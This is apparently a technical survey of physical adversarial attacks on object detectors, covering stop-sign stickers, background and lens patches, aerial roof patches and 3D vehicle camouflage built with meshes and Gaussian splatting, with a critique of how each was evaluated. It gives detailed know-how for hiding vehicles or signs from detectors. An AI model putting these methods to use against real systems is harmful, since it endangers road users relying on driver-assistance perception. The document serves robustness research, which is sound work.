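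They also fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over many frames would therefore still stop, and asked whether anyone could construct examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions".

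Lu and colleagues named two weaknesses in their experiment. They had hardly tested different angles, and their loss included outputs that don't determine whether YOLO reports a sign, such as box coordinates. A third weakness, more important in hindsight, is that they computed each disturbance for a single photograph, without expectation over transformation (EOT). So the experiment showed that patterns made for one view fail in others, but it didn't test patterns made for many views.

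A follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested a printed sign that another team had used to fool a classifier. The sign fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN. The classifier had received a picture cropped to the sign and resized, so the pattern always appeared at about the same size and position. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and can't place it very accurately, so the pattern reaches the later layers slightly shifted and at varying sizes.

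The sceptics' position didn't last long. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported a construction that fooled both detectors and worked on physical objects, although it needed large changes to the picture.

### Three replies with stop signs

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, used EOT against Faster R-CNN. They let the program change the whole red area of a stop sign but not the white lettering. They made three strongly altered signs. One was meant to be detected as a person, another as a sports ball, and the third was meant to produce any wrong result.

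Chen and colleagues photographed each of the three signs indoors from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The signs succeeded in 93%, 93% and 73% of the positions, counting as a success any case where "stop sign" was not the detector's top prediction. But 11 of the 15 positions were within 15 degrees of head-on. They tested each sign only once at 60 degrees, from 1.5 metres, and the detector recognised all three as stop signs. They attribute this to their training, which did not simulate the distortion of a slanted view.

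The driving test gave more impressive results. Chen and colleagues placed each altered sign next to a real one and drove slowly towards them from about 60 metres away. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the altered "person" sign as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and never recognised the other two as stop signs in 445 and 367 frames. A majority vote over those frames would not identify any of the altered signs as a stop sign. The camera approached along only one path, so the test shows much more about the effect of distance than of angle.

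Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLOv2 with either a poster that covers the whole stop sign or two stickers that leave most of it visible. They filmed from about nine metres away until the sign left the picture. YOLOv2 reported no stop sign in 86% of the frames indoors and 73% outdoors with the poster, and in 85% and 64% with the stickers. They report no control with a clean sign, so YOLOv2 may have missed the sign in some of those frames anyway.

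The patterns stopped working when poor light, distance or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering visible. The stickers also failed when they began to leave the picture before the rest of the sign did. The poster didn't have this problem, probably because some of its pattern is visible whenever any of the sign is.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested the widest range of viewpoints in *Seeing isn't Believing*. They filmed a stop sign from 5 to 25 metres away at angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, with stickers covering a fifth to a quarter of it. They trained the stickers to lower YOLOv3's scores for the sign and to change the features that the network computes in earlier layers. During training, they pasted the sign and its pole into realistic street scenes. On average, the detector missed the sign in 60% of frames filmed square-on and 83% of those filmed at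 60 degrees.

Surprisingly, the attack worked better at 60 degrees, where the camera records half as much of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on clean signs to check whether it struggles with slanted signs in general. Averaged over the four distance ranges, it missed the clean sign in 2% of frames when the sign was square-on and in 9% at 60 degrees. That could explain about 7 points of the attack's 23-point improvement, so the stickers seem to work better at an angle.

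The attack's success rate was higher at long range, at 89% between 20 and 25 metres compared with 70% between 10 and 15 metres. But the detector missed the clean sign in about 15% of frames in the far range and almost none in the near range, which could account for most of the difference. The clean control is essential for interpreting these rates, because YOLOv3 found the clean sign in only 72% of frames at 60 degrees and more than 20 metres.

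Zhao and colleagues also made posters that cause the detector to report a stop sign where there is none. On a cloudy day, these succeeded in more than 98% of the frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away at all four angles, and less often from further away. Viewpoint affected them in the opposite way to patches that hide an object, because the detector must see the pattern clearly to report a false object, while anything that makes a real object harder to recognise helps to hide it. To extend the posters' range, the researchers placed one pattern inside another, one for long distances and one for short ones.

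| Study | Detector | Distance | Angle | Clean sign as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | YOLO | 0.5 and 1.5 m, small prints | hardly varied | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 1.5–12 m indoors, from 60 m in the car | up to 60°, but above 30° only at 1.5 m | in the driving test |
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | up to 9 m | about 0° | none reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 5–25 m | 0° to 60° | yes |

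The replies settle most of the dispute for flat signs. A fixed pattern can hide a stop sign in most frames of a normal approach, and Zhao and colleagues found that it can also work at wide angles. The original worry was justified only for patterns computed for a single view.

A stop sign is an easy object in this respect because only one of its faces matters. Whenever the detector could recognise the sign, the pattern on that face is also visible, and it covers the same share of the sign from every angle. A car can be recognised from the rear, the side, the front or above, and a patch on one of these surfaces is out of view from several of the other directions. None of the four experiments tested this, so their results at 60 degrees are weak evidence of how well a patch on the rear of a car would work when seen from 60 degrees.

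### How a patch affects a box it doesn't touch

If the object blocks the camera's view of its own patch, an attacker can place the patch elsewhere, such as beside the object, on the ground or on another vehicle. This can work because a detector's prediction for each box also depends on the image around that box.

Every output value of a convolutional network depends on a limited area of the input, its receptive field. Each layer computes its values from small windows of the layer before, so the area grows with depth. If layer $l$ uses windows $k_l$ values wide and layer $i$ shrinks the picture by a factor of $s_i$, the receptive field after $n$ layers has a width of

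$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{n}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i .$$

In a small hypothetical network that alternates five times between a layer with windows three values wide and a layer that halves the picture's width and height using windows two values wide, each output value depends on an area 94 pixels wide. Four more layers with windows three values wide, without further halving, widen that area to 350 pixels. In a picture 416 pixels wide, a grid cell 32 pixels wide would therefore depend on most of the picture. Pixels near the edge of the area usually have less influence than those in the middle, because fewer paths connect them to the output.

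Detectors can also learn to use a stop sign's surroundings during training, since stop signs usually stand on poles beside roads. When Lu and colleagues cropped their clean photographs to the sign, YOLO's detection rate fell from 30% to 11%. Zhao and colleagues found that signs without a pole were easier to hide. Outdoors, their stickers' success rate against YOLOv3 was 77% without the pole and 53% with it. Patterns trained with realistic backgrounds also did better than those trained with random ones, at 53% against 31%. The surroundings can therefore make an object harder to hide, and a patch in the background may be able to weaken that effect.

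Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, built a patch meant to hide objects without touching them. The training for DPatch, an earlier patch of this kind, allowed colour values outside the range from 0 to 1, so no picture file or printer could reproduce the result. When Lee and Kolter restricted the values to that range, DPatch became weak.

Lee and Kolter attribute this to DPatch's loss, which optimises the patch so that the detector reports it as the only object in the image. Once the grid cell responsible for the patch reports it, the loss hardly penalises detections elsewhere. Lee and Kolter instead maximised the detector's ordinary training loss for the objects actually in the image, so every cell responsible for one of those objects helps update the patch.

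They tested both versions on YOLOv3 with COCO photographs. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel-wide picture, covered 4% to 8% of its area, and appeared at random positions. The scores in the table are average precision, averaged over all 80 labels.

| Detection threshold | No patch | DPatch, valid colours | Lee and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
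| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The drop is large at every threshold, but false boxes also lower the score, so the drop doesn't measure the share of objects hidden. Because the patch was placed at random, it could sometimes cover an object.

The physical evidence is much more limited. Lee and Kolter printed the patch on ordinary paper, held it in front of a webcam and recorded demonstrations without reporting success rates. The patch had less influence on distant objects. When it was at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress detections of distant objects, and it failed against objects detected with very high confidence. It could hide moving objects as long as the patch stayed still.

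A moving camera would be a harder test because near things shift across the picture faster than distant ones (parallax). Suppose the object is straight ahead at 20 metres and the patch stands 10 metres away, two metres to the side. With the camera from the beginning of this section, the patch is 200 pixels from the object in the frame, or 43 pixels in the network's input. After the camera moves 7.5 metres forward, the gap in the input grows to 173 pixels. The receptive field of the small invented network reaches 175 pixels in each direction, so the patch is about to lose its influence while the object is still 12.5 metres away. The patch's one advantage over a patch on the object is that it looks larger for its size, because it is closer to the camera.

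### A patch on the lens

A pattern on the camera's lens avoids both foreshortening and self-occlusion because it stays in the same place and at the same size in every picture. This is still a physical attack, since the pattern changes the light before the sensor records it, but the attacker needs access to the camera.

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, studied this with blurry, partly transparent coloured ovals. Their aim was to make YOLOv5 miss stop signs while it went on finding cars, people and other objects. For each pixel they mix the original value with the colour of the oval:

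$$\text{result}=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{colour},$$

where $\alpha$ is the opacity. If a pixel has a value of 0.8, the oval a value of 0.2 and the opacity is 0.3, the result is 0.62. The pattern therefore can't replace part of the scene, as an opaque patch does, and has to work with whatever is behind it.

Most studies choose the position of a patch in advance. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) gives the corner of the image and the centre of the object as typical choices, and *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) reports that DPatch used the top left corner. Zolfi and colleagues instead adjust the positions of the ovals during training. Since whole-pixel positions aren't differentiable, the researchers describe each oval's centre with continuous coordinates from −1 to 1 and place the oval using an affine mapping.

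The first term of the loss lowers the product of objectness and class probability for stop signs. The second reduces the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, which also steers the ovals towards better positions. The third penalises changes in the scores of other objects, and the fourth keeps the colours printable.

For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the pattern on transparent film, attached it to a camera and pointed the camera at a screen. According to their abstract, the patch prevented the detection of 42% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects. Their introduction gives the 42% as a fall in average precision, which is a different measure. Either way, the effect is modest compared with results for patterns on the signs themselves. A weaker effect is plausible because a sign can appear almost anywhere in the picture,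 while the ovals stay in fixed positions and have to leave everything else recognisable. Zolfi and colleagues optimised the ovals' positions, sizes and colours together, so the figure doesn't show how much the choice of position contributed.

*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) also treats position as something to optimise, along with colour, width and transparency. Its attack is black-box.

### Patches on and around cars, seen from the air

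The geometry is simpler for aerial cameras, because a patch on a car's roof faces upwards and a camera overhead sees it square-on whichever way the car is pointing. A drone can circle the car and keep the patch in view as long as it stays above roof height, but the driver behind can't see it. How much the patch is foreshortened depends on the camera's angle above the horizon. At 60 degrees the patch keeps 87% of its depth in the image, and at 30 degrees it keeps half.

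In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared a patch on a car's roof with one on the ground around the car. The roof patch measured 119 by 84 centimetres. The ground patch consisted of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. They trained the patterns largely with the method of Thys and colleagues, against a YOLOv3 model they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They then photographed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

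In their example pictures, the detector gave two cars in the car park objectness scores above 0.9 without patches, and 0.315 and 0.396 with patches on their roofs. The score of a car in the side street fell from 0.914 to 0.288 when it stood between the strips. All three patched scores are below the detection threshold of 0.5, so the detector no longer reports these cars. These examples don't show how often this happens.

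The score for the strips is remarkable because the pattern covers no part of the car, and a strip 20 centimetres wide looks very thin from that height. In the example camera with $f$ = 1,000 pixels, it would be five pixels across from 40 metres. The strips stay on the ground, so they stop working when the car drives off. *CBA* (2023), short for "contextual background attack", also uses the surroundings to attack aerial detectors.

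Du and colleagues measure the effect over many pictures by averaging the percentage drop in each car's objectness score. For the car between the strips, the drop is (0.914 − 0.288) / 0.914, or 68%. This measure captures effects that a count of missed cars would overlook, but it can also make a failed attack look useful. For example, the detector still reports a car whose score falls by 40%, from 0.95 to 0.57.

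Patches did much worse in another drone test. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested patches meant to attract false detections and suppress detection of the objects around them, but reported no frame in which they worked as intended. A patch about 1.2 metres square on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect.

Work from 2026 keeps to the simpler placement. *ARMOR* (2026), which trains aerial detectors to resist patches, reuses Du and colleagues' set-up with a patch on the roof and a stationary camera above a street. It excludes cases where something such as a tree or lamp post partly hides the patch or the car. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* attacks a detector retrained on the overhead image dataset that Du and colleagues used, and still describes physical attacks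 in aerial imagery as relatively underexplored.

### Size, position and content

When one patch works and another doesn't, the cause may be a difference in size, position or pattern. Few experiments change only one of these.

The best comparison of patch content comes from Lee and Kolter. Their patch and the corrected DPatch had the same range of sizes and random positions, yet at the lowest threshold the detector scored 13.8 with their patch and 39.6 with DPatch. The Jeep test also suggests that content matters. Its patch had no visible effect, although it was larger than the one Du and colleagues put on roofs and was in the same kind of place. This is only a hint, because the two studies had different aims and equipment.

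Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of size digitally by varying how much of the stop sign the pattern covered, with 10,000 pictures for each pattern. The success rate reached about 90% when the pattern covered a fifth of the sign and levelled off at around 97% at a quarter. Part of the increase may come simply from covering more of the sign, which a plain grey control like Liang and colleagues' could test.

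Du and colleagues' example scores can't show whether a patch works better on the roof or on the ground, because the ground strips have almost twice the area of the roof patch and a different pattern, and the pictures come from different places and heights. Even a test with identical patches would settle the question for only one camera path. A drone camera directly overhead sees a patch on the roof but not one on the rear, while a camera in a car following behind sees only the one on the rear. A drone camera behind the car at 45 degrees sees both, each foreshortened by about 30%.

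## Covering the whole surface of a 3D object

A patch on one panel of a car is out of view for some cameras. The main solution that still uses a fixed pattern is full-surface camouflage, an adversarial texture that covers most or all of an object's visible surface, like a paint job. The camera then records some of the pattern whichever way the car points, which removes the problem of self-occlusion. Distance and light still affect the attack, and the texture has to work in many more views than a patch on the rear.

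### Training on a 3D model

The training program needs a 3D model of the object to calculate where each part of the texture appears as the camera moves. Most of these models are meshes, surfaces made of many small flat triangles. A UV map links each point on the mesh to a point on a flat picture, the texture. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a texture of 512 by 512 pixels. If that texture were spread evenly over 20 square metres of bodywork, each pixel would cover a square about 9 millimetres wide.

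One training step then runs as follows:

1. The program picks a picture of the car, usually from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that also records the camera's position and the light.
2. A renderer, the part of the program that turns a 3D model into an image, draws the car with the current texture from the same position and in the same light.
3. The program puts the drawn car into the picture in place of the original.
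4. The program computes the detector's loss and updates the texture as it would for a flat patch, but works backwards through the renderer as well as the detector.

Liu and colleagues write the third step as

$$I_{\text{adv}} = m\odot R(\theta_p,\theta_l,M,T)+(1-m)\odot I,$$

where $I$ is the original picture, $R$ the renderer, $\theta_p$ the relative position of car and camera, $\theta_l$ the light, $M$ the mesh and $T$ the texture. The mask $m$ is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

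The fourth step only works if the renderer is differentiable. Ordinary renderers aren't, because a pixel switches abruptly between showing the door and showing the road behind it. CAMOU, a vehicle camouflage method from 2018, avoided this problem by training a second network to imitate the renderer. Liu and colleagues replace the abrupt switches with gradual blends, so the program can calculate how each visible texture pixel affects the picture.

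Self-occlusion also causes trouble during training, because the detection loss changes only the parts of the texture visible in the current picture, while the term that keeps the pattern smooth changes the whole texture at every step. Training on views from the left gradually smooths away the pattern on the right, so Liu and colleagues freeze all hidden pixels until they come back into view.

A 3D model also allows more realistic lighting. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* points out that the uniform brightness changes used in patch training don't fully account for the object's shape. Its method varies light, material and viewpoint inside the renderer, so sunlight from the left can leave a car's right doors in shade.

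### Patterns that repeat

Clothing turns and folds, so nobody can predict which part will face the camera. A repeating pattern helps. Suppose a torso is a cylinder one metre around. A distant camera sees half of the cloth, but only the middle 25 centimetres face it to within 45 degrees. If the pattern repeats every 12.5 centimetres, this strip always contains at least one complete copy, whichever way the wearer turns. A single patch 25 centimetres wide fits completely into the strip from only one direction. Hu, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to clothes with AdvTexture, in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022).

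The copies have to be small, which reduces the maximum distance at which they work. For the example camera with $f$ = 1,000 pixels, a copy 12.5 centimetres wide is 31 pixels across at four metres and only 6 at 20 metres.

A repeating pattern also lets one texture fit different car models. A UV map belongs to one model, so a texture trained with it doesn't fit any other. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead use triplanar mapping, which projects the same repeating square onto the car from three directions and chooses between the projections according to which way the surface faces. They could therefore optimise one texture on five simulated cars and apply it to five others. However, the same square has to work on the doors, the bonnet and the roof, whereas a UV-mapped texture can give each panel its own pattern.

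### From UPC to RAUCA

Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), from 2019, was designed to extend patches to people and other objects that are not flat or rigid. It imitated bending with image transformations but did not use a 3D model. According to Suryanto and colleagues, later studies found that its effect was limited when the viewing angle changed.

Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), from 2021, used a differentiable renderer and aimed for a less garish pattern that would draw both the network's and people's attention away from the car. It covered only part of the surface. The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) of 2022 extended the texture to the whole car. Both used an older renderer that left out shadows and reflections. The Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA), also from 2022, included these effects by using a neural network as the renderer, and ACTIVE added triplanar mapping, a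 more accurate way to apply the texture.

Suryanto and colleagues measured how much the renderer matters. They tested each texture first on images from the method's own renderer and then on the same kind of car in CARLA, which produces more realistic images. The scores are YOLOv3's average precision for cars, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Texture | Method's own renderer | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
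| None | – | 100 |
| DAS | 89 | 96 |
| FCA | 52 | 92 |
| DTA | 17 | 42 |
| ACTIVE | 1 | 7 |

FCA looked fairly successful in its own renderer but had almost no effect in the simulator, where reflections on the metallic paint hid much of the pattern. Both tests were run on a computer, so the comparison doesn't include the further loss of effectiveness from printing the pattern.

Suryanto and colleagues also ran a wider test with controls. YOLOv3 scored 91 without camouflage, 70 with random colours and 60 with an ordinary camouflage pattern. With the adversarial textures, it scored 77 for FCA, 33 for DTA and 20 for ACTIVE. Roughly 20 to 30 points of any texture's effect may therefore come from the car looking unusual. FCA may be better than this result suggests, because researchers usually run rival methods themselves in such comparisons, and other groups got better results with it.

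For a physical test, they printed two Tesla cars at one-tenth scale and wrapped one in the ACTIVE texture. YOLOv3 scored 91 on the plain car and 9 on the wrapped one. YOLOv7, which they had not used in training, scored 95 and 49.

*RAUCA* (2024) addressed weather by training on pictures simulated in CARLA under varied weather settings, with a renderer that reproduces each picture's light and weather on the textured car. The extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), also places the texture on the car more precisely. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) still uses simulated pictures from CARLA, to optimise car textures against systems that combine several cameras into a view of the road from above.

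### Gaussian splatting

A mesh takes a long time to build, and a simulated street never looks quite like a real one. 3D Gaussian splatting starts from photographs instead. It represents a scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids, often simply called splats. How strongly a splat contributes at a point $\mathbf x$ depends on

$$g(\mathbf x)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu)\right),$$

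where $\boldsymbol\mu$ is its centre and the matrix $\Sigma$ sets its size, shape and orientation. The value is 1 at the centre and fades smoothly to nearly 0. Each splat also has an opacity and a colour.

To draw a picture, the program projects the splats onto the image and blends them from front to back. If the splats at one pixel have colours $c_i$ and opacities $a_i$ there, the pixel's colour is

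$$C=\sum_i c_i\,a_i\prod_{j<i}(1-a_j).$$

Suppose the front splat has a brightness of 0.9 and an opacity of 0.6, and the one behind it has a brightness of 0.2 and an opacity of 0.5. The wall behind them is opaque and has a brightness of 0.5. The pixel's brightness is 0.54 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.68. The calculation is differentiable, and lowering the front splat's brightness by 0.1 lowers the pixel's by 0.06.

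Training adjusts the splats until their renderings closely match photographs taken from many sides. The model can then be rendered from new viewpoints. It includes the real object's shape, its reflections and the street around it, so splats can narrow the gap between a rendering and a photograph.

Splats also allow something that paint can't do. Their colour may depend on the viewing direction, which is useful for copying reflections. But if an attack changes these colours freely, it can give the same spot one colour from the left and another from the right, and nobody can print such a texture. (*ComplicitSplat* (2025) turns this property of splat models into an attack of its own.)

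*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGA, the first attack built on this basis. Training changes only the part of each splat's colour that is the same from every direction. PGA also keeps the splats close to the object's surface, so that those with adversarial colours aren't hidden behind other splats from some viewpoints.

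PGA trains on one viewpoint at a time and moves to the next as soon as the detector misses the car, so that easy views don't use up the training. Before each update of the texture, it adds faint background noise that makes the car easier to detect. The texture then has to fool the detector in a slightly harder image, which should stop it from depending on one particular background.

### PGA by angle, distance and coverage

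Lou and colleagues compared PGA with six earlier methods in CARLA. They placed the camera 5 to 20 metres away, looking down at 20 to 60 degrees, and took a picture every 10 degrees around the car. All the textures covered only part of the bodywork, which makes them easier to apply to a real car. The next table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision at each downward angle, averaged over distance and weather. PGA had full access to this detector during training.

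| Downward angle | No camouflage | ACTIVE | RAUCA | PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 91 | 57 | 46 | 21 |
| 30° | 87 | 61 | 44 | 5 |
| 40° | 88 | 65 | 47 | 4 |
| 50° | 79 | 44 | 23 | 4 |
| 60° | 65 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

PGA's average score is 7, but its score at 20 degrees is three times as high. The good results at 60 degrees are partly due to the detector, which also had trouble with the clean car at that angle.

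Distance made little difference to PGA. Its score, averaged over four detectors, stayed between 21 and 26 at all four distances, while RAUCA's rose from 37 at 5 metres to about 50 at 15 and 20 metres. The supplement to *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* shows, using textures that cover the whole car, that coverage mattered much more than distance.

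| Distance | No camouflage | ACTIVE, partial | ACTIVE, full | RAUCA, partial | RAUCA, full | PGA, partial | PGA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 74 | 44 | 12 | 37 | 11 | 23 | 5 |
| 10 m | 89 | 64 | 16 | 39 | 10 | 22 | 6 |
| 15 m | 90 | 63 | 20 | 51 | 12 | 26 | 7 |
| 20 m | 90 | 61 | 14 | 50 | 11 | 21 | 6 |

At every distance, both older methods did better with full coverage than PGA did with partial coverage. So how much of the car the pattern covers can matter more than the method used to make it, and a comparison that gives one method more surface than another is weak evidence about either method.

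Lou and colleagues then made physical versions for a 1:24-scale toy Audi and a full-size Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan. They filmed the Golf with a drone, fed 282 frames into PGA and applied the resulting pattern as stickers. The table lists the results for Faster R-CNN, the detector PGA was trained against.

| Test | No camouflage | PGA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 5–20 m | 83 | 4 |
| Toy car from 50 cm | 86 | 21 |
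| Toy car from 100 cm | 90 | 22 |
| Full-size car, filmed by drone | 88 | 26 |

The physical scores are five to seven times as high as the simulated one, though still far below those of the clean cars. At this scale, the toy car's distances correspond to 12 and 24 metres, but a metre of air is too little to add haze. The full-size result is the most realistic one here, but it comes from a single car, with no breakdown by angle and no full-size comparison with another method.

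It's unclear from these tests how much of PGA's success comes from the splats. In the simulated comparison, Lou and colleagues built the splat model from CARLA pictures so that every method had the same material, which removed the advantage of starting from real photographs. PGA's lead over RAUCA, averaged over four detectors, was about 21 points in simulation but only 8 or 9 in the physical tests on the toy car, where that advantage should show. The cars and distances differ, so this is a rough comparison, but it gives no sign that PGA loses less effectiveness than RAUCA between simulation and a real surface.

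### R-PGA: changing light and difficult views

The splats in PGA keep the light of the day on which someone took the photographs. A grey door in full sun can look the same as a white door in shade, and an ordinary splat stores only the result. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, therefore give each splat separate values for its own colour (albedo), its roughness, how metallic it is and which way it faces. The light that leaves a point towards the camera, in direction $\omega_o$, is then

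$$L_o(\omega_o)=\int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i.$$

The integral adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. The factor $f_r$ describes how the material reflects that light, and $\omega_i\cdot n$, where $n$ is the surface normal, reduces the contribution of light arriving at a shallow angle. Training changes only the albedo, the part a printer can reproduce, and can use many kinds of light.

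Splitting the whole street into material and light this way failed because the photographs show its outer parts from too few sides. R-PGA therefore uses splats only for the car, and a separate image model redraws the background to match the new light.

R-PGA also practises difficult views more often. It divides all combinations of angle, distance and light into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. Whenever training uses a bin, its score moves halfway towards the latest loss. The probability of drawing bin $i$ next is

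$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau$ set to 1. Every score starts at 10, so the program tries unused bins early on.

This correction is probably weaker than it sounds. If the losses are confidences between 0 and 1, the program eventually draws the hardest possible bin only about 2.7 times as often as the easiest. Lou and colleagues prove that the method lowers an upper bound on the worst loss, provided the scores equal the current losses. But with 100 bins, this bound can be up to 4.6 above the worst loss, so it guarantees very little about the worst view when losses only range from 0 to 1.

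The CARLA tests covered six kinds of weather, the same four distances as before and downward angles from 0 to 90 degrees. Averaged over six detectors, the score was 61 for a clean car, 16 for PGA and 7 for R-PGA. R-PGA's score was 10 without the extra training on difficult views and 13 without the separate treatment of light. Both seem to help, and the treatment of light helps more. The clean car's low score reflects how often these detectors miss cars seen from steep angles, even without an attack.

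The physical test again used a toy car at 1:24 scale. Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 pictures per texture from 20 to 50 centimetres away and ran YOLOv3 on them. The rival textures included ones from GCAC, a 2025 method that tries to resolve conflicts between updates from different views, and RAUCA-E2E, the extended version of RAUCA.

| Texture | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
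|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| ACTIVE | 35 | 24 | 40 | 33 |
| GCAC | 64 | 23 | 82 | 56 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36 | 22 | 45 | 35 |
| R-PGA | 30 | 18 | 36 | 28 |

Light changes how the camera records the printed colours. GCAC was nearly as good as RAUCA-E2E in normal light but lost most of its effect in low light. Even R-PGA's score doubled between normal and low light, although its training had included different kinds of light. Lou and colleagues report that R-PGA leads the best competitor, which they give as RAUCA-E2E, by 6.1 points. But ACTIVE did slightly better than RAUCA-E2E, so the lead is 4.4 points. This physical test didn't include PGA, so we don't know whether R-PGA improves on it outside the simulator. There is no full-size test of R-PGA either.

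### How complete is all-round evasion?

A success rate averaged over the full circle of viewing angles can mask a sector in which the attack fails. If a texture hides a car from every angle except a 40-degree sector on each side, its average success rate is 78%, but a detector that views passing cars from the side would detect every one of them.

Liu and colleagues tested textures in CARLA from 36 directions and at downward angles from 0 to 50 degrees, counting a success when the detector's confidence fell below 50%. Most earlier textures worked well from the front, the rear and above, but became much weaker when a low camera looked at the side of the car. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger uncovered area visible from there. Training also tends to concentrate the effect in compact regions at the front and rear, so they randomly blank out blocks of the texture during training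 to spread the effect more evenly. Their own texture weakened least from the side.

In *R-PGA*, Lou and colleagues found that three earlier methods failed at similar angles, and they too blame the car's shape and its uncovered parts. The difficult views may therefore depend more on the car than on any particular texture. But both groups used CARLA, so some of the similarity could come from the simulator.

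Cameras in cars view other cars from a low angle. A camera mounted 1.5 metres up looks down at the middle of another car at about 9 degrees from 5 metres away and 2 degrees from 20 metres away. PGA was weakest at 20 degrees, the lowest angle in its test. The simulated tests in both Liu and colleagues' work and R-PGA include level views, but R-PGA's toy car pictures were taken at 30 and 60 degrees. The evidence for physical textures is therefore stronger for drones and security cameras mounted high up than for driver-assistance systems.

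A single texture has to compromise between views. The conflict is greatest between views that share a panel, such as a door seen straight on from 5 metres and at an angle from 20 metres. It is smaller between front and rear because no camera sees both at once, so an attacker can design their patterns almost separately if each panel has its own. Repeating textures are more constrained because a change that helps on the roof also changes the doors.

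Full-surface camouflage is also easy to notice. ACTIVE has one loss term that pulls the texture towards the main colours of the background and another that keeps it smooth. Suryanto and colleagues found that the smoothness term slightly improved the attack, lowering YOLOv3's score from 22 to 20. Using both terms weakened it, raising the score to 28, and they still describe the texture as abstract and similar to graffiti. PGA has a setting that controls how strongly training favours printable colours, background colours and small changes to the car. In the supplement, Lou and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1, and Faster R-CNN's score rose from 3 to 88, so the attack practically disappeared.

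More recent work tries to avoid this conflict. *VFACamou* uses an image generator to produce clothing patterns that match the colours and light of the surroundings. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits photographs of cars so that the camouflage blends in with the scene or borrows motifs from it. The textures are less conspicuous, but the method doesn't explicitly model the car's 3D shape or changes of viewpoint, which full-surface camouflage was meant to handle.

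## Switching patches as the viewpoint changes

A fixed pattern has to compromise between views that show the same panel, even if it covers the whole car. A patch that switches with the viewpoint avoids this, and in theory it can't do worse than a fixed one. But in the 2020 measurements by Hoory and colleagues, switching sometimes helped and sometimes made the attack much less effective. Their best-known result came from a patch that didn't switch.

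### Why ideal switching never does worse

Suppose the views of a car fall into groups, such as "from behind" and "from the side". Group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the frames, and $L_k(p)$ is the average loss of patch $p$ in that group. If the car has several screens, $p$ stands for the patterns on all of them. A fixed patch has to minimise the weighted sum of the losses, whereas a switched patch can minimise each group's loss separately:

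$$\sum_k w_k \min_p L_k(p)\ \le\ \min_p \sum_k w_k L_k(p).$$

To prove the inequality, let $p^*$ be the best fixed patch. Its loss in group $k$ can't be lower than the lowest loss any patch reaches in that group, so $L_k(p^*)\ge\min_p L_k(p)$ for every $k$. Multiplying both sides by $w_k$ and summing over the groups gives the result.

In this invented example, each group makes up half the frames and only three patches exist.

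| Patch | Loss from behind | Loss from the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| A from behind, B from the side | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Patch C is the best fixed patch, although it isn't the best in either group. Switching between A and B lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.25.

The inequality holds whatever $L_k$ measures. If $L_k$ is the share of frames in which the detector still finds the car, ideal switching never lowers the attack's success rate. But training minimises detection scores, and a patch with a lower average score can still hide the car in fewer frames.

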